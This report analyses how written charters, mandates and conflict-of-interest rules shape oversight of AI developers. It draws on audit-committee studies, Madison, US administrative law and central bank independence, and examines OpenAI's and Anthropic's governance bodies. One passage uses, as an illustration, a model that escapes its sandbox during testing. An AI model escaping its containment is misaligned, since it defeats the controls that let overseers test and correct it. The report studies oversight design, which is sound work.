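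To make the comparison fairer, Ashraf and colleagues compared the fifth of companies with the longest charters to the fifth with the shortest, weighting them so that the two groups had similar measured characteristics, and the result held. They acknowledge that this method can't correct for companies choosing their own charters, but consider the problem less serious because every listed company had to publish one. That argument is unconvincing, since the rules let companies decide much of the content. They are right not to claim that longer charters caused the improvement.

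Sometimes the bias runs in the opposite direction. The American Accounting Association's *Cybersecurity Breaches and the Role of Information Technology Governance* summarises research showing that companies that have suffered a data breach are more likely to write detailed information technology duties into the audit committee's charter. Researchers who didn't check which came first might conclude that these duties cause breaches. Similarly, OpenAI may well add rules on internal testing to its safety committee's charter after the Hugging Face attack, and a later study could then find stricter charters at the AI developers with the worst incidents.

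Lawyers also influence what charters say. The law firm Wachtell Lipton advises companies to limit audit committee charters to what is necessary and feasible, because a duty that the committee hasn't performed "may be considered evidence of lack of due care". A short charter may therefore reflect either neglect or legal caution. But the advice also shows how a charter could change conduct. Directors who believe that a court may hold an unperformed duty against them have a reason either to perform it or to keep it out of the charter.

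For an AI safety committee, removing the duty could be the worse outcome. Suppose a draft charter requires the committee to review every dangerous internal test, and the company's lawyers point out that the committee has time for only half of them. The company could hire analysts to help it review them all, or it could delete the requirement. Deleting it reduces the legal risk at almost no cost, but leaves the tests unreviewed. A regulator or controlling nonprofit that wants the reviews done therefore needs some say over which duties the company can remove from the charter.

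These questions are hard to settle with newer data. Pandit points out that American law now requires audit committees to have clear written authority, so researchers can no longer learn much by comparing companies with and without it. They would do better to follow companies that a new rule forced to change their charters and compare them with similar companies that the rule didn't affect. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is a poor test because it changed the committees' membership, funding and authority over auditors at the same time as their written duties.

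### Following the charter without understanding the subject

A committee can perform every duty in its charter and still fail to catch problems. An older review, *The corporate governance effects of audit committees*, found only limited and mixed evidence that audit committees had their claimed benefits. Most of the research it reviewed looked at whether committees existed, who sat on them and how active they were, and there was very little evidence about how they worked in practice.

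*Inexpert Supervision*, a field study published in 2025, draws on interviews with 20 company directors, with and without expertise in cybersecurity, about how they oversaw that risk. Directors without expertise often made a sincere effort, but the study concludes that their oversight was mostly symbolic, even when they did the same things as the experts. For example, both groups might receive the same briefing from the head of security, but only a director who understood the subject would be likely to notice what it left out.

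Twenty interviews can't show how common this is, and the researchers had to judge which oversight was symbolic. But if they are right, studies that count duties or meetings will miss much of the difference between good and bad committees. Cybersecurity is also closer to AI safety than accounting is, because few directors understand it and its threats change quickly.

By this standard, OpenAI's committee, whose members include AI experts, is better placed than Anthropic's. But Anthropic's two committee members could still ask useful questions about incentives, deadlines and who is accountable for a decision.

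### Powers to stop, and risks that nobody oversees

An audit committee oversees a company's accounts and doesn't normally decide whether a product is safe to sell. The committees that monitor clinical trials are more like OpenAI's safety committee, because they can recommend stopping a trial. The people running the trial still make the decision, though, whereas OpenAI's committee can, on paper, require the company to halt a release. Trial committees can also base their charters on a model called DAMOCLES, which *The Lancet* published in 2005.

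Even a binding power may cover too little. Meta's Oversight Board can make binding decisions on whether a particular post stays up, but its policy recommendations are only advisory, and Meta has changed its policies without the board. The company can therefore obey every ruling and still rewrite the rules that apply to all other posts. An AI safety committee would have the same weakness if it could halt a single release but had no say over the tests that all models must pass.

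A charter can also be useful just by making someone responsible. Delaware's courts have considered two cases in which a company's board had not assigned any committee to oversee its central safety risk. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned food safety at the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries, and a 2021 case concerned aircraft safety at Boeing, to which the aviation regulator had delegated some of its oversight work.

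Every company in the audit committee studies had already given the job to a committee, so the studies only compare better and worse descriptions of a duty that somebody holds. They provide little evidence about what a charter does where nobody holds the duty. There, even a short charter would show staff which directors should hear about a serious safety problem, and would make it harder for those directors to say afterwards that the problem was someone else's responsibility.

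## Do written mandates bind public bodies?

Most public bodies don't write their own mandates, whereas listed companies choose much of what goes into their audit committees' charters. A legislature passes the law that creates a central bank or a regulator, and the body may work under that law for decades, including under governments that would have preferred a different law. Public bodies are therefore a useful test of whether a written mandate still has force after the people who agreed on it have left.

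### Parchment barriers

James Madison is the classic sceptic of written limits on power. In *Federalist No. 48*, published in February 1788 during the debate over ratifying the US Constitution, he asked whether it was enough to define the powers of the legislature, the executive and the courts precisely, and then trust "these parchment barriers against the encroaching spirit of power". Most American constitutions of the time relied on such definitions, but Madison thought experience had shown that the drafters greatly overrated this protection.

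Madison expected the strongest branch to encroach on the others, and he thought the legislature was the strongest branch in a republic. Its powers were broad and hard to define, so it could disguise an encroachment as ordinary lawmaking. It also controlled the money, including the pay of officials in the other branches, which made them dependent on it.

Madison's evidence came from two states. Virginia's constitution expressly separated the three branches, but Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of the state, complained that it provided no barrier between them. Judges and executive officers relied on the legislature for their pay, and some relied on it to stay in office. The legislature had decided many disputes that belonged in court, and its direction of the executive was becoming routine. In Pennsylvania, a Council of Censors met in 1783 and 1784 to check whether the government had obeyed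 the constitution. It found that the legislature had passed many laws without first printing them for the public, violated the right to trial by jury, and changed judges' salaries, which the constitution required to be fixed.

Two examples chosen by an advocate don't show how often written limits fail. Madison also argued only that limits on paper are not a sufficient guard, which is a narrower claim than his famous phrase suggests. Pennsylvania's council could identify the breaches because it had a written constitution to compare with the legislature's conduct. Madison's remedy was to give each branch some control over the others, so the weaker ones could defend themselves.

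By this reasoning, the approval right held by OpenAI's safety committee matters more than any description of its duties, because management needs the committee's approval. But the committee's powers are loosely defined and it depends on the company it oversees, the two weaknesses that worried Madison.

### Control by procedure

*Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Control* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1987) makes the best-known case that a text can control a public body. It distinguishes two ways for politicians to control an agency. They can monitor its decisions and reward or punish it, which takes time they don't have, or they can write procedures into law that influence its decisions in advance.

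Two years later, in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast explained why punishing an agency after it acts often fails, even if everyone can see what it did. A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows the problem. Suppose pollution policy ranges in strictness from 0 to 10. The House of Representatives wants 4, the Senate wants 6 and the president wants 8. Each prefers policies closer to its own number, and a new law needs the consent of all three. With no policy in place, they start at 0 and compromise on 5. The agency then has to carry out the law.

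| What the agency does | What the politicians can do about it |
|---|---|
| Sets policy at 5, as agreed | There is nothing to correct |
| Sets policy at 7 | Nothing, because the president prefers 7 to anything lower and vetoes a reduction |
| Sets policy at 9 | They can reduce it, but to no less than 7, because the president likes 9 better than anything below that |

The agency can make a lasting change if it picks a new policy that at least one of the three politicians will defend. The politicians could agree originally only because they started from 0, and they can't return there. In practice, the new policy also gains supporters outside government who will resist a reversal. Releasing an AI model has a similar effect, because customers soon depend on it and the overseer then has to argue for taking it away.

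Legislators who know exactly what they want can write it into the law, but the right policy often depends on facts that nobody knows yet. McCubbins and colleagues argue that legislators can then control an agency by making it move slowly and publicly. In formal rulemaking, an American agency has to announce that it is considering a change, invite comments, hold a hearing with witnesses and cross-examination, and publish evidence for its decision. The delay, which critics complain about, gives politicians time to intervene while the old policy is still in force.

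Procedures can also favour particular groups, which McCubbins and colleagues call stacking the deck. The law can do this by deciding who has to prove what. A drug company must prove that its product is safe before selling it, whereas a chemical company could sell its product unless the government proved it dangerous. Without good evidence either way, only the chemical would be sold. This resembles the difference between an approval right and a veto right.

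A group that can take part in an agency's decisions will also complain when the agency departs from the law. McCubbins and colleagues compare these complaints to fire alarms, which let politicians respond to trouble without constantly looking for it. They expect the arrangement to work on "autopilot", without a new law, because the favoured groups keep up the pressure after the original legislators have left.

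This is a strong answer to Madison, since it describes how words written years earlier could still affect a decision. But the autopilot follows what the groups want now, which may differ from the law's original purpose. If a group loses interest or dissolves, the policy can drift without anyone objecting. McCubbins and colleagues think politicians won't mind, because they care about a policy only as long as their supporters do. That is less reassuring when the policy is meant to prevent a rare disaster, since the public may lose interest long before the danger has passed.

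### The Clean Air Act

McCubbins and colleagues illustrate their theory with American air pollution law. In 1970 Congress gave the new Environmental Protection Agency simple procedures and a lot of freedom. Two years later, a federal court in *Sierra Club v. Ruckelshaus* required the agency to prevent significant deterioration of air already cleaner than national standards required. According to the article, most politicians had not expected the ruling, and they disagreed too much to restore the earlier policy. When Congress amended the law in 1977, it mostly changed the procedures.

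The debates show how much politicians cared about details that look purely administrative. Congress created a National Commission on Air Quality to study the new rules. Several members whose states or districts stood to lose from the rules tried to suspend them until the commission reported. The Senate rejected one such proposal by 63 votes to 31, and the House rejected another by 199 to 156.

Car warranties caused a similar dispute. The 1970 law made manufacturers guarantee their pollution controls for five years or 50,000 miles, and independent mechanics feared that drivers would take their cars only to authorised dealers. The House wanted to cut the guarantee to 18 months or 18,000 miles and let the EPA lengthen it only with the consent of the Federal Trade Commission, which had already warned that the guarantee could harm competition. Given the commission's known views, the short guarantee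 would predictably have been likely to stay. The Senate refused to give the commission this power, and the two chambers settled on two years or 24,000 miles.

Another dispute was about who represented the EPA in court. The Department of Justice defended the agency's rules and was historically close to the president, so it could weaken a rule it disliked by defending it badly. The House tried to let the EPA use its own lawyers in the lower courts, but the department kept overall control. An overseer of an AI company could have the same problem if it had to rely on the company's lawyers to enforce its powers.

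This history is good evidence that politicians believe procedures affect policy, but weaker evidence that they are right, because the article doesn't compare similar agencies with different procedures. Most attempts to write a favourable procedure into the law failed because opponents understood what it would do.

Later research is mixed. In a survey of state administrators published in *Regulation and Governance*, Woods found that elected officials seemed to have less influence over rules that agencies were legally required to analyse formally, especially by comparing costs and benefits. The theory predicts the opposite. An agency may find it easier to resist a politician when it can point to an official analysis. However, the survey measured administrators' perceptions of influence, and they may not have noticed indirect pressure.

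Agencies can also avoid procedures that a legislature wrote to restrain them. *Unstacking the Deck* examines laws that entitle people accused of breaking a regulation to an in-person hearing. Agency prosecutors can sometimes use administrative summary judgment to skip the hearing without the defendant's consent. Courts have upheld this, reasoning that some hearings would be futile. Summary judgment saves time, but it also lets officials remove a protection that Congress may have included to limit enforcement. But Bressman suggests in *Procedures as Politics in Administrative Law* that courts may have developed some procedural rules to keep agencies roughly in line with what legislators want. The effect of a procedure therefore depends partly on whether judges enforce it.

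### How to score a central bank's independence

Central banks allow a broader test because many countries have one and their results can be compared by inflation. Most governments want stable prices in the long run. But one facing an election or a budget deficit may want the central bank to create money now, and a law can make the bank independent enough to refuse.

In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) scored the central bank laws of up to 72 countries, 21 industrial and 51 developing, over four periods between 1950 and 1989. They deliberately scored only the text of the laws, not how governments applied them. They marked each of 16 features from 0 to 1 and combined the marks into a single score.

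| Part of the law | Weight | Example of a mark of 1 | Example of a mark of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The governor's appointment, term, dismissal and other jobs | 20% | The governor's term is longer than eight years | The government can dismiss the governor unconditionally |
| Control over monetary policy | 15% | The bank has the final word on its legal objectives | The government always has the final word |
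| Stated objectives | 15% | Stable prices come first, and the bank prevails if goals conflict | The objectives leave out stable prices |
| Limits on lending to the government | 50% | The bank may not make direct loans | The law sets no limit |

Suppose a governor has a five-year term (0.50), the cabinet chooses him (0.25) but can dismiss him only for reasons unrelated to policy (0.83), and he may not hold another government job (1.00). These scores average about 0.65, which adds 0.13 to the bank's total. Cukierman and colleagues chose the weights by judgement, but equal weights gave similar results.

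In the 1980s West Germany had the highest score, 0.69, and Poland the lowest, 0.10. The United States scored 0.48 and Japan 0.18. The typical developing country had almost the same score as the typical industrial one, so any large difference in how well their central banks resisted pressure must have come from something other than the text.

### Why the law predicted inflation only in rich countries

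To see whether independent banks had lower inflation, Cukierman and colleagues calculated the share of money's value that inflation destroyed each year:

D = inflation ÷ (1 + inflation)

If prices double in a year, inflation is 1 and D is 0.5, because money has lost half its value. Using D keeps a few countries with extreme inflation from dominating the results. They then estimated how D varied with the legal score and with turnover, the average number of times the bank changed its governor each year, while allowing for differences between periods.

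| | Industrial countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Change in D for each extra point of legal score | −0.06 | +0.01, not statistically significant |
| Change in D for each extra change of governor a year | −0.08, marginally significant | +0.28 |
| Observations (one country in one period) | 79 | 135 |

In rich countries, a legal score of 0.7 instead of 0.2 was associated with a D 0.03 lower, which could mean inflation of about 5% instead of 9%. In developing countries, the law made no visible difference, but a central bank that changed governors 0.7 times a year instead of 0.2 had a D 0.14 higher, which could mean inflation of about 32% instead of 11%.

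Argentina shows why turnover was the better guide. Its law gave the central bank governor a four-year term, but by tradition the governor offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed. Between 1950 and 1989, governors lasted about a year on average. Such a governor had little reason to refuse a loan to the finance minister or to plan beyond the next election. Across all the countries, the legal term of office explained little of the actual turnover.

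Turnover is an imperfect measure too, because an obedient governor can keep the job for years. Iceland had the lowest turnover among the industrial countries and the highest inflation. Without Iceland, the odd association between higher turnover and lower inflation in these countries disappears, and the result for the law becomes stronger.

Most of the law's apparent effect in rich countries came from the limits on lending to the government. The provisions on the governor, on control over policy and on the bank's objectives added nothing significant. A lending limit forbids a particular act, and anyone with access to the accounts can check whether the bank has obeyed it. An objective such as stable prices is harder to check, because a bank can claim to be pursuing it while doing almost anything.

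Cukierman and colleagues found no significant relationship between the legal score and the growth of credit to the public sector, even in industrial countries. This casts some doubt on the explanation that the law lowered inflation by restricting loans to the government, since such loans should then have grown more slowly under stricter laws. The limits on lending may have been partly a sign that a country already disliked inflation.

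Inflation can also cause turnover, because a government may blame the governor for high inflation and replace him. Comparing each period with the one before, Cukierman and colleagues found that high turnover and high inflation each predicted the other, which they describe as a vicious circle. The association remained strong after an adjustment designed to remove the effect of inflation on turnover. But decades of unstable politics could have caused both, and the adjustment couldn't remove that influence.

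With data extending into the 1990s and more control variables, *Inflation in Developing Countries* (2001) found that governor turnover often had no significant relationship with inflation, and that where it did, the result depended on including countries with high inflation. Rapid changes of governor may therefore be more a feature of monetary crises than a general explanation of inflation.

The law may also matter more in developing countries than the 1992 study suggested. *The Legal Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Atchariyachanvanich, 2003) used 1990s data from 18 of them and found lower long-term inflation where legal independence was higher. Legal enforcement, measured by features such as clear objectives, accountability and transparency, was separately significant in the short-term results. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a law granting independence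 may work better if outsiders can see how the bank uses it.

### When a new law changes conduct

Governments can write a strong law quickly. *Central Bank Reform, Liberalization and Inflation in Transition Economies* (Cukierman, Miller and Neyapti, 2001) found that reformers in 26 formerly socialist countries gave their new central banks a lot of legal independence during the 1990s, despite large price shocks. Whether such a reform changes conduct depends on the politics around it.

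Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, argue that reforms, such as those of central banks, should matter most in countries with intermediate constraints on politicians. A new law has little abuse left to prevent where courts, legislatures and voters already restrain politicians, and politicians can ignore it where almost nothing restrains them. In countries between these extremes, politicians have both an opportunity to misuse the central bank and a reason to obey a law that stops them. Consistent with this argument, central bank reforms reduced inflation in countries with intermediate constraints and had little or no effect in the others.

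Acemoglu and colleagues found that reform changed little where politicians face strong constraints, as they usually do in rich countries. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the law itself kept inflation low there. The two studies cover different periods and ask different questions, but one explanation fits both. Voters and officials who disliked inflation may have kept it low and also written strict laws for their central banks. If so, other countries could copy the laws without getting the same result.

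Japan's experience supports this explanation. Its central bank had one of the weakest laws among the industrial countries, but inflation was only about 3% in the 1980s because the Ministry of Finance, which strongly influenced the bank, was unusually opposed to inflation. Researchers comparing countries can't measure such attitudes well, so they may mistake the effects of those attitudes for effects of the law. Romelli (2021) examines why and how countries reform their central banks. Researchers need to understand this before they can tell how much of the improvement after a reform came from the law.

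Even a successful reform can move the problem elsewhere. Acemoglu and colleagues report that government spending tended to rise in the countries where reform reduced inflation, a pattern they call the seesaw effect. Politicians who can no longer use the central bank to please their supporters may spend more instead. Similarly, if a committee controls only public releases, an AI developer could respond by using unreleased models more inside the company. The risk might then be as large as before, even though the committee's record would look good.

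### Bodies with competing duties

A mandate may also give a body conflicting duties. The usual example is the American Minerals Management Service, which leased offshore oil tracts and collected the revenue while also regulating safety on the rigs. The government broke it up after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. One disaster can't establish that the interest in revenue weakened the safety work, because a regulator whose only duty is safety can also lack money, inspectors or expertise. Splitting an agency doesn't supply any of these, and it may separate the safety staff from people who understand the industry.

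Central bank laws allow a limited comparison. Cukierman and colleagues gave a bank a lower mark if its law combined price stability with a possibly conflicting goal, such as full employment. These marks didn't significantly predict inflation in either group of countries. Only West Germany and the Philippines had an unequivocal legal mandate for price stability, so an effect is hard to detect. In the 1980s, inflation averaged about 3% a year in West Germany and 13% in the Philippines.

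What a central bank did may have mattered more than its stated goals. Cukierman and colleagues also surveyed monetary specialists about practice in 23 countries, including whether the bank gave subsidised loans to promote development and how tightly it limited its lending. The resulting score predicted inflation well among the 22 countries with enough data, while the legal score did not. However, the specialists presumably knew each country's inflation rate when they answered, which could have influenced their opinion of its bank.

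OpenAI's nonprofit also has two jobs, making grants and overseeing a company. These compete for attention, though they don't conflict directly, and the nonprofit has no known staff for oversight. A rule that directors must consider only the mission doesn't prevent this competition, because grantmaking serves the mission too. A separate budget would give oversight some protection.

### Enforcers, beneficiaries and measurable duties

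Public mandates seem to bind best when someone outside the body can enforce them. In the Clean Air Act case, a court made the EPA change its policy although the administration had opposed the change. The court enforced the mandate, but the politicians failed to keep control, which shows that an outside enforcer may read a text differently from the people who wrote it. Mandates can also fail when a government replaces the people who apply them, as Argentina did with its central bank governors, or changes the remit, as Britain and the United States have done with their AI institutes.

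The people a mandate protects also need to be organised enough to notice a breach and complain. America's independent mechanics had about 400,000 repair shops and an obvious loss, and Congress cut the warranty by more than half. Delaware's Attorney General considers OpenAI's beneficiaries to be all of humanity, but these beneficiaries have no association, receive no notice of the safety committee's decisions and can't attend its meetings. Groups such as Not For Private Gain try to flag breaches on their behalf but have to rely on public documents and testimony. If the committee had to announce a planned release some weeks ahead and publish its reasons, as an American agency does with a new rule, outsiders could object before the release.

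Measurable duties make such complaints easier to prove. The central bank results are only suggestive, but they favour rules like the lending limits over general statements of purpose. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a rule that after a model escapes its sandbox, staff may not resume the test until the safety committee has consented in writing. An auditor could check compliance just by comparing the date of the consent with the date the test resumed.

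## How do charters deal with conflicts of interest?

A conflict of interest is a tie or incentive that could sway an overseer's judgement away from the duty in the charter. Even a precise and enforceable duty does little if overseers gain from neglecting it. Honest overseers can be affected too, since someone whose savings depend on a company's success may sincerely overestimate the arguments for releasing its next model. Charters mainly use five tools against conflicts of interest: bars on holdings, separate membership, recusal, disclosure, and independent pay and funding.

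### How each tool can fail

A charter can bar overseers from owning shares in the company or taking part of its profits. Outsiders can check compliance fairly easily, and the bar removes the most obvious reason to favour a profitable release. But it may not cover shares in a supplier or rival, hopes of a later job at the company, or donations the company might make to the overseer's employer. The oversight body itself can also have a financial interest that its members don't personally share, as OpenAI's nonprofit does through its stake in the PBC.

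With separate membership, nobody sits on both the oversight body and the board it oversees, so members don't have to judge their own decisions. But separate overseers know less about the company and depend more on what its managers tell them.

Recusal means a member with a conflict stays out of the affected decision. It lets a body keep an expert who has a single conflicting interest. It works badly when that interest affects most of the body's work, or when most members share it and few remain to decide. Recusal also requires someone to notice the conflict, and often only the member concerned knows about it.

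Disclosure takes little effort and excludes nobody, but it leaves the conflict in place and relies on colleagues to allow for it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) discusses the possibility that disclosure might backfire. A director who has declared a tie may feel free to argue harder for what he wants, and his colleagues may trust him more because he was open about it. A board can reduce this risk by deciding after each declaration, without the director, whether he may vote.

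Independent pay and funding keep the company from using money to reward or punish its overseers. Auditors lack this protection because the companies they audit pay them. Advance funding, like Meta's payments into its Oversight Board's trust, protects overseers for some years, but the company regains its leverage when the money runs low.

### OpenAI's overlapping boards

Until September 2026, Zico Kolter was the only director of OpenAI's nonprofit who did not also sit on the board of its public benefit corporation. *Not For Private Gain* argues that this overlap is one of the main obstacles to independent oversight, because the nonprofit's directors would mostly be judging their own decisions.

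Overlap between the two boards has some advantages. Directors who sit on both have read the PBC's papers and heard its managers argue, so they don't depend on a summary. On safety and security, they must also consider only the mission, whichever board they are sitting on. Their duties are more likely to conflict on other business. For example, if the PBC gives the nonprofit generous free support, the nonprofit benefits while the PBC's other stockholders bear part of the cost, and the same directors have to represent both sides.

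The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI requires directors who serve on the boards of both the nonprofit and the public benefit corporation (PBC) to take annual training on their duties to each. The PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, which helps directors who don't know which duty applies but does little for those who know and still have a reason to favor the company. The compliance officer also works for the PBC, which the nonprofit is supposed to control.

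*Not For Private Gain* calls on OpenAI to report how directors have handled actual conflicts and whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers. Separate lawyers would probably help more than a yearly course, because they could warn the directors during a negotiation that the nonprofit's interests differ from the public benefit corporation's.

Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. In July 2026, David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American bank BNY, joined both boards. Both banks are significant enough customers that OpenAI profiles them on its website. It isn't obvious which way such a tie would influence a safety decision, because a bank may want a better model as soon as possible but would also suffer if criminals used that model to break into its systems. The conflict is clearer in commercial matters, such as the prices OpenAI charges.

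The memorandum requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, meaning that they aren't employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. But the PBC's own board decides whether a relationship is serious enough to do so. Sam Altman is the only director in management, so OpenAI easily meets the test if only management roles count against independence. Not For Private Gain still rates the company "potentially noncompliant" because it considers a majority of the directors entangled with OpenAI's business, either through companies they run that are OpenAI customers or through investments in the industry.

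Outsiders can't settle this disagreement because OpenAI hasn't published its standard for independence or the details of its conflict of interest policy. The memorandum requires the policy to be "robust" but doesn't specify what it must contain. The memorandum also doesn't ban directors' holdings outright or set a rule for when a director must withdraw from a vote.

### Does Paul Christiano meet the second-director condition?

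The memorandum also gave OpenAI a year from the restructuring, until late October 2026, to have a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had not named one when Not For Private Gain wrote its September review. Later that month, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the SSC. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He attends the PBC's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

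The two states worded their conditions differently. The Delaware Department of Justice requires at least two nonprofit directors, including the SSC's chair, who don't serve on the PBC's board. Kolter and Christiano meet this condition, as long as an observer doesn't count as serving on the board. California instead requires "at least one current NFP director", in addition to the SSC's chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. (NFP is the memorandum's abbreviation for the nonprofit.)

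Christiano's observer seat is unlikely to be a problem under either version. The memorandum gives Kolter full rights to observe the PBC's board and still treats him as a director who serves only the nonprofit. An observer hears the discussion but doesn't vote, so he doesn't have to defend the board's decisions as his own.

The word "current" is more awkward. Read literally in a document signed in October 2025, it means someone who was on the nonprofit's board then. Christiano wasn't, so one of the existing directors would have had to leave the PBC's board. But "current" could also mean someone who is a director at the deadline, and Christiano was one by then. Even Not For Private Gain seems to accept this looser reading, since its summary omits the word and it objects that the two directors who joined in July serve on both boards, not that they were new.

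Christiano's appointment meets Delaware's condition and achieves the apparent purpose of California's, though it may not satisfy California's exact wording. The foundation linked the appointment to its commitments to the two states but didn't claim that it fulfilled this commitment. Following the literal wording would have been harder for OpenAI, because a director with an established role in the company would have had to give up a vote there.

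The two readings make little difference to the balance on the nonprofit's board. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the nonprofit had nine directors, eight of whom also sat on the PBC's board. If one of the eight left the PBC's board, seven of the nine (78%) would still sit on both. If a newcomer joined only the nonprofit's board instead, eight of ten (80%) would sit on both. Under either reading, directors who sit on both boards could easily outvote the rest.

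The appointment could matter more on the SSC, which is smaller. The memorandum bars only the committee's chair from the PBC's board, so the other members may sit on both. With Christiano, the committee has at least two members who haven't taken part in the PBC's decisions as directors.

### Christiano's government post

Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at CAISI, the American government's centre for testing advanced AI. The foundation announced that he would recuse himself there from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Recusal from OpenAI matters alone would have left a conflict of interest, because a bad result for a competitor's model could help OpenAI. American law also generally forbids federal officials to work on matters that affect the finances of an organisation they help to direct.

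This recusal deprives the government of Christiano's work on evaluating frontier models, which is what he is best known for at CAISI and its predecessor. He also still knows what he learned about other companies' models and the government's testing methods. Confidentiality rules can forbid him to share that information, but his compliance is harder to check than his absence from a meeting.

The announced recusal covers only Christiano's government work. If CAISI found a serious weakness in an OpenAI model, the SSC might have to decide whether to delay the model's release, and Christiano would be assessing the work of his government colleagues. He might give their findings too much weight, but he might also be the committee member best able to understand them. A charter could require him to declare the tie in such a case and still let him take part.

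### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic relies mainly on barring its Long-Term Benefit Trust's trustees from holding a stake in the company. When Ben Bernanke joined the trust, Anthropic explained that trustees own no equity in the company, don't share in its profits and are paid only for their time and service. It didn't say how much they are paid or by whom. The trust's share brings in no income, which suggests that the money comes from Anthropic. Fixed pay is much less of a conflict than shares would be, because a trustee earns no more if a model sells well. But the conflict would be more serious if the company could reduce or withhold the pay of trustees who displease it.

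The rule against owning equity in Anthropic applies only to trustees, but the directors they elect are the ones who vote on releases. Anthropic pointed out in 2023 that companies often pay directors in shares to align them with stockholders. A trustee with no financial interest could therefore choose a director who has one. As stated, the rule also covers only Anthropic equity, so it wouldn't exclude a trustee who owned shares in a rival or a chip maker, although the trust's internal rules may be stricter.

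Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search, and only Neil Buddy Shah remains. The trustees now elect their own successors and only have to consult the company, so management can't simply choose its overseers. However, the trustees may pick people with similar opinions and connections, and if they want to keep a good working relationship with the company, they have a reason to avoid candidates it dislikes.

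Morley and colleagues present one-year terms as a way for trustees to re-evaluate one another frequently. A trustee who wants to stay therefore has to keep the others' confidence. Depending on fellow trustees is safer than depending on the chief executive, but it could discourage a trustee from dissenting alone.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's move from Anthropic's trust to an executive job at the company exposed a gap in these rules. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, had joined the trust. He left about seven months later to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. He reports to Daniela Amodei, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*.

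Cuéllar went directly from the trust to the company, so he was presumably still a trustee when he and the company discussed the job. There is no evidence that this affected his work as a trustee, and he had originally planned to lead two programmes at Stanford University. But a trustee who hopes to work for Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its leaders, even if he owns none of its shares. A waiting period of a year or two between leaving the trust and joining the company would largely remove that reason.

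His move also left only three of the five trustees in place while Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the trust filled one of the two vacancies in October. Removing a conflict can thus weaken the overseer for a while. The same may have happened on Anthropic's board. The trust lost one of its directors there when Jay Kreps resigned, and loops presumes that he did so because of a conflict of interest.

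The table compares the main rules for OpenAI's nonprofit directors and Anthropic's trustees with those for officials at CAISI.

| Tool | OpenAI's nonprofit directors | Anthropic's trustees | CAISI officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar on holdings | The memorandum has no outright ban | No equity in Anthropic and no share of its profits | Officials generally can't work on matters that affect their own finances |
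| Separate membership | The SSC's chair and one other director must stay off the PBC's board | Trustees must be independent of management and investors | No complete ban on outside posts, since Christiano has one at OpenAI's nonprofit |
| Recusal | OpenAI has not published its policy | Anthropic's announcements mention no rule | Christiano stays out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations |
| Disclosure | OpenAI has not published its policy | Anthropic's announcements mention no rule | Many federal officials must report their finances |
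| Pay and funding | The PBC must give the nonprofit reasonable support free of charge | Pay only for time and service, probably from Anthropic | Public money |

### Ties that formal rules leave out

Rules on independence usually concern jobs, money and family, because a company can list these and a court can check them. Friendship, gratitude and a shared career are harder to define. Hwang and Kim studied social ties of this kind between directors and chief executives in *It Pays to Have Friends* (2009). A director may meet every formal test and still find it hard to vote against a friend or question the person who got them the seat.

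These ties are difficult to avoid in AI safety, where the same people move between companies, nonprofits and government. Christiano has worked for OpenAI, served as one of Anthropic's first trustees and tested models for the government, and he now helps oversee OpenAI. This history could make him sympathetic to former colleagues, but it could also make him harder to mislead, and someone respected throughout the field can probably disagree with any one company without much risk. It isn't possible to tell from his past jobs which effect is stronger.

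An overseer can form new ties to a company by working closely with it after joining. Anthropic expects Bernanke to contribute to its economic research as well as serve as a trustee. He may understand the company better as a result, but he will also be helping staff whose leaders he is supposed to hold to account.

Charitable grants could create another conflict of interest that a ban on owning shares doesn't cover. Kahn reports that Anthropic is putting 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, which is separate from the trust and will give money to philanthropic organisations. He also cites reports that the share offering could value the company at more than $2 trillion, which would make the 5% worth over $100 billion. Shah's global health charity or Richard Fontaine's think tank could benefit from a large grant even if neither man owned Anthropic shares. This is only a possibility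 so far, but the trust could prevent it by making organisations that trustees run ineligible for the fund's grants.

### The cost of excluding experts

The main argument against strict rules is that they exclude the people who know most. Few people understand how to test the most advanced models, and many learned how by working for the companies that build them. A charter that barred anyone who had ever worked for OpenAI would have kept Christiano off its safety committee. The seat might instead go to a director who has no ties but cannot tell whether a technical explanation is complete, the weakness that *Inexpert Supervision* found in the oversight of cybersecurity.

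Not every strict rule has this effect. Anthropic's bar on equity didn't stop Christiano from becoming a trustee in 2023. The present trustees come from global health, national security, economics and physics, but the trust may have wanted a wider range of experience. The bar is probably a greater deterrent now than in 2023, because a researcher with valuable Anthropic shares would have to give them up to become a trustee and could lose a great deal of money if the price kept rising.

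Drafters can limit this loss by matching the rule to the role. Someone who votes on whether to release a model should have no financial interest in the result. An expert who only explains test results can have more ties if the voting members know about them and also hear from someone else. For former employees, a waiting period makes more sense than a permanent ban. A three-year rule, for example, would have let Christiano join the SSC, since he left OpenAI in 2021, but excluded someone who had worked on the models under review.

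## What happens when oversight work is delegated to outsiders?

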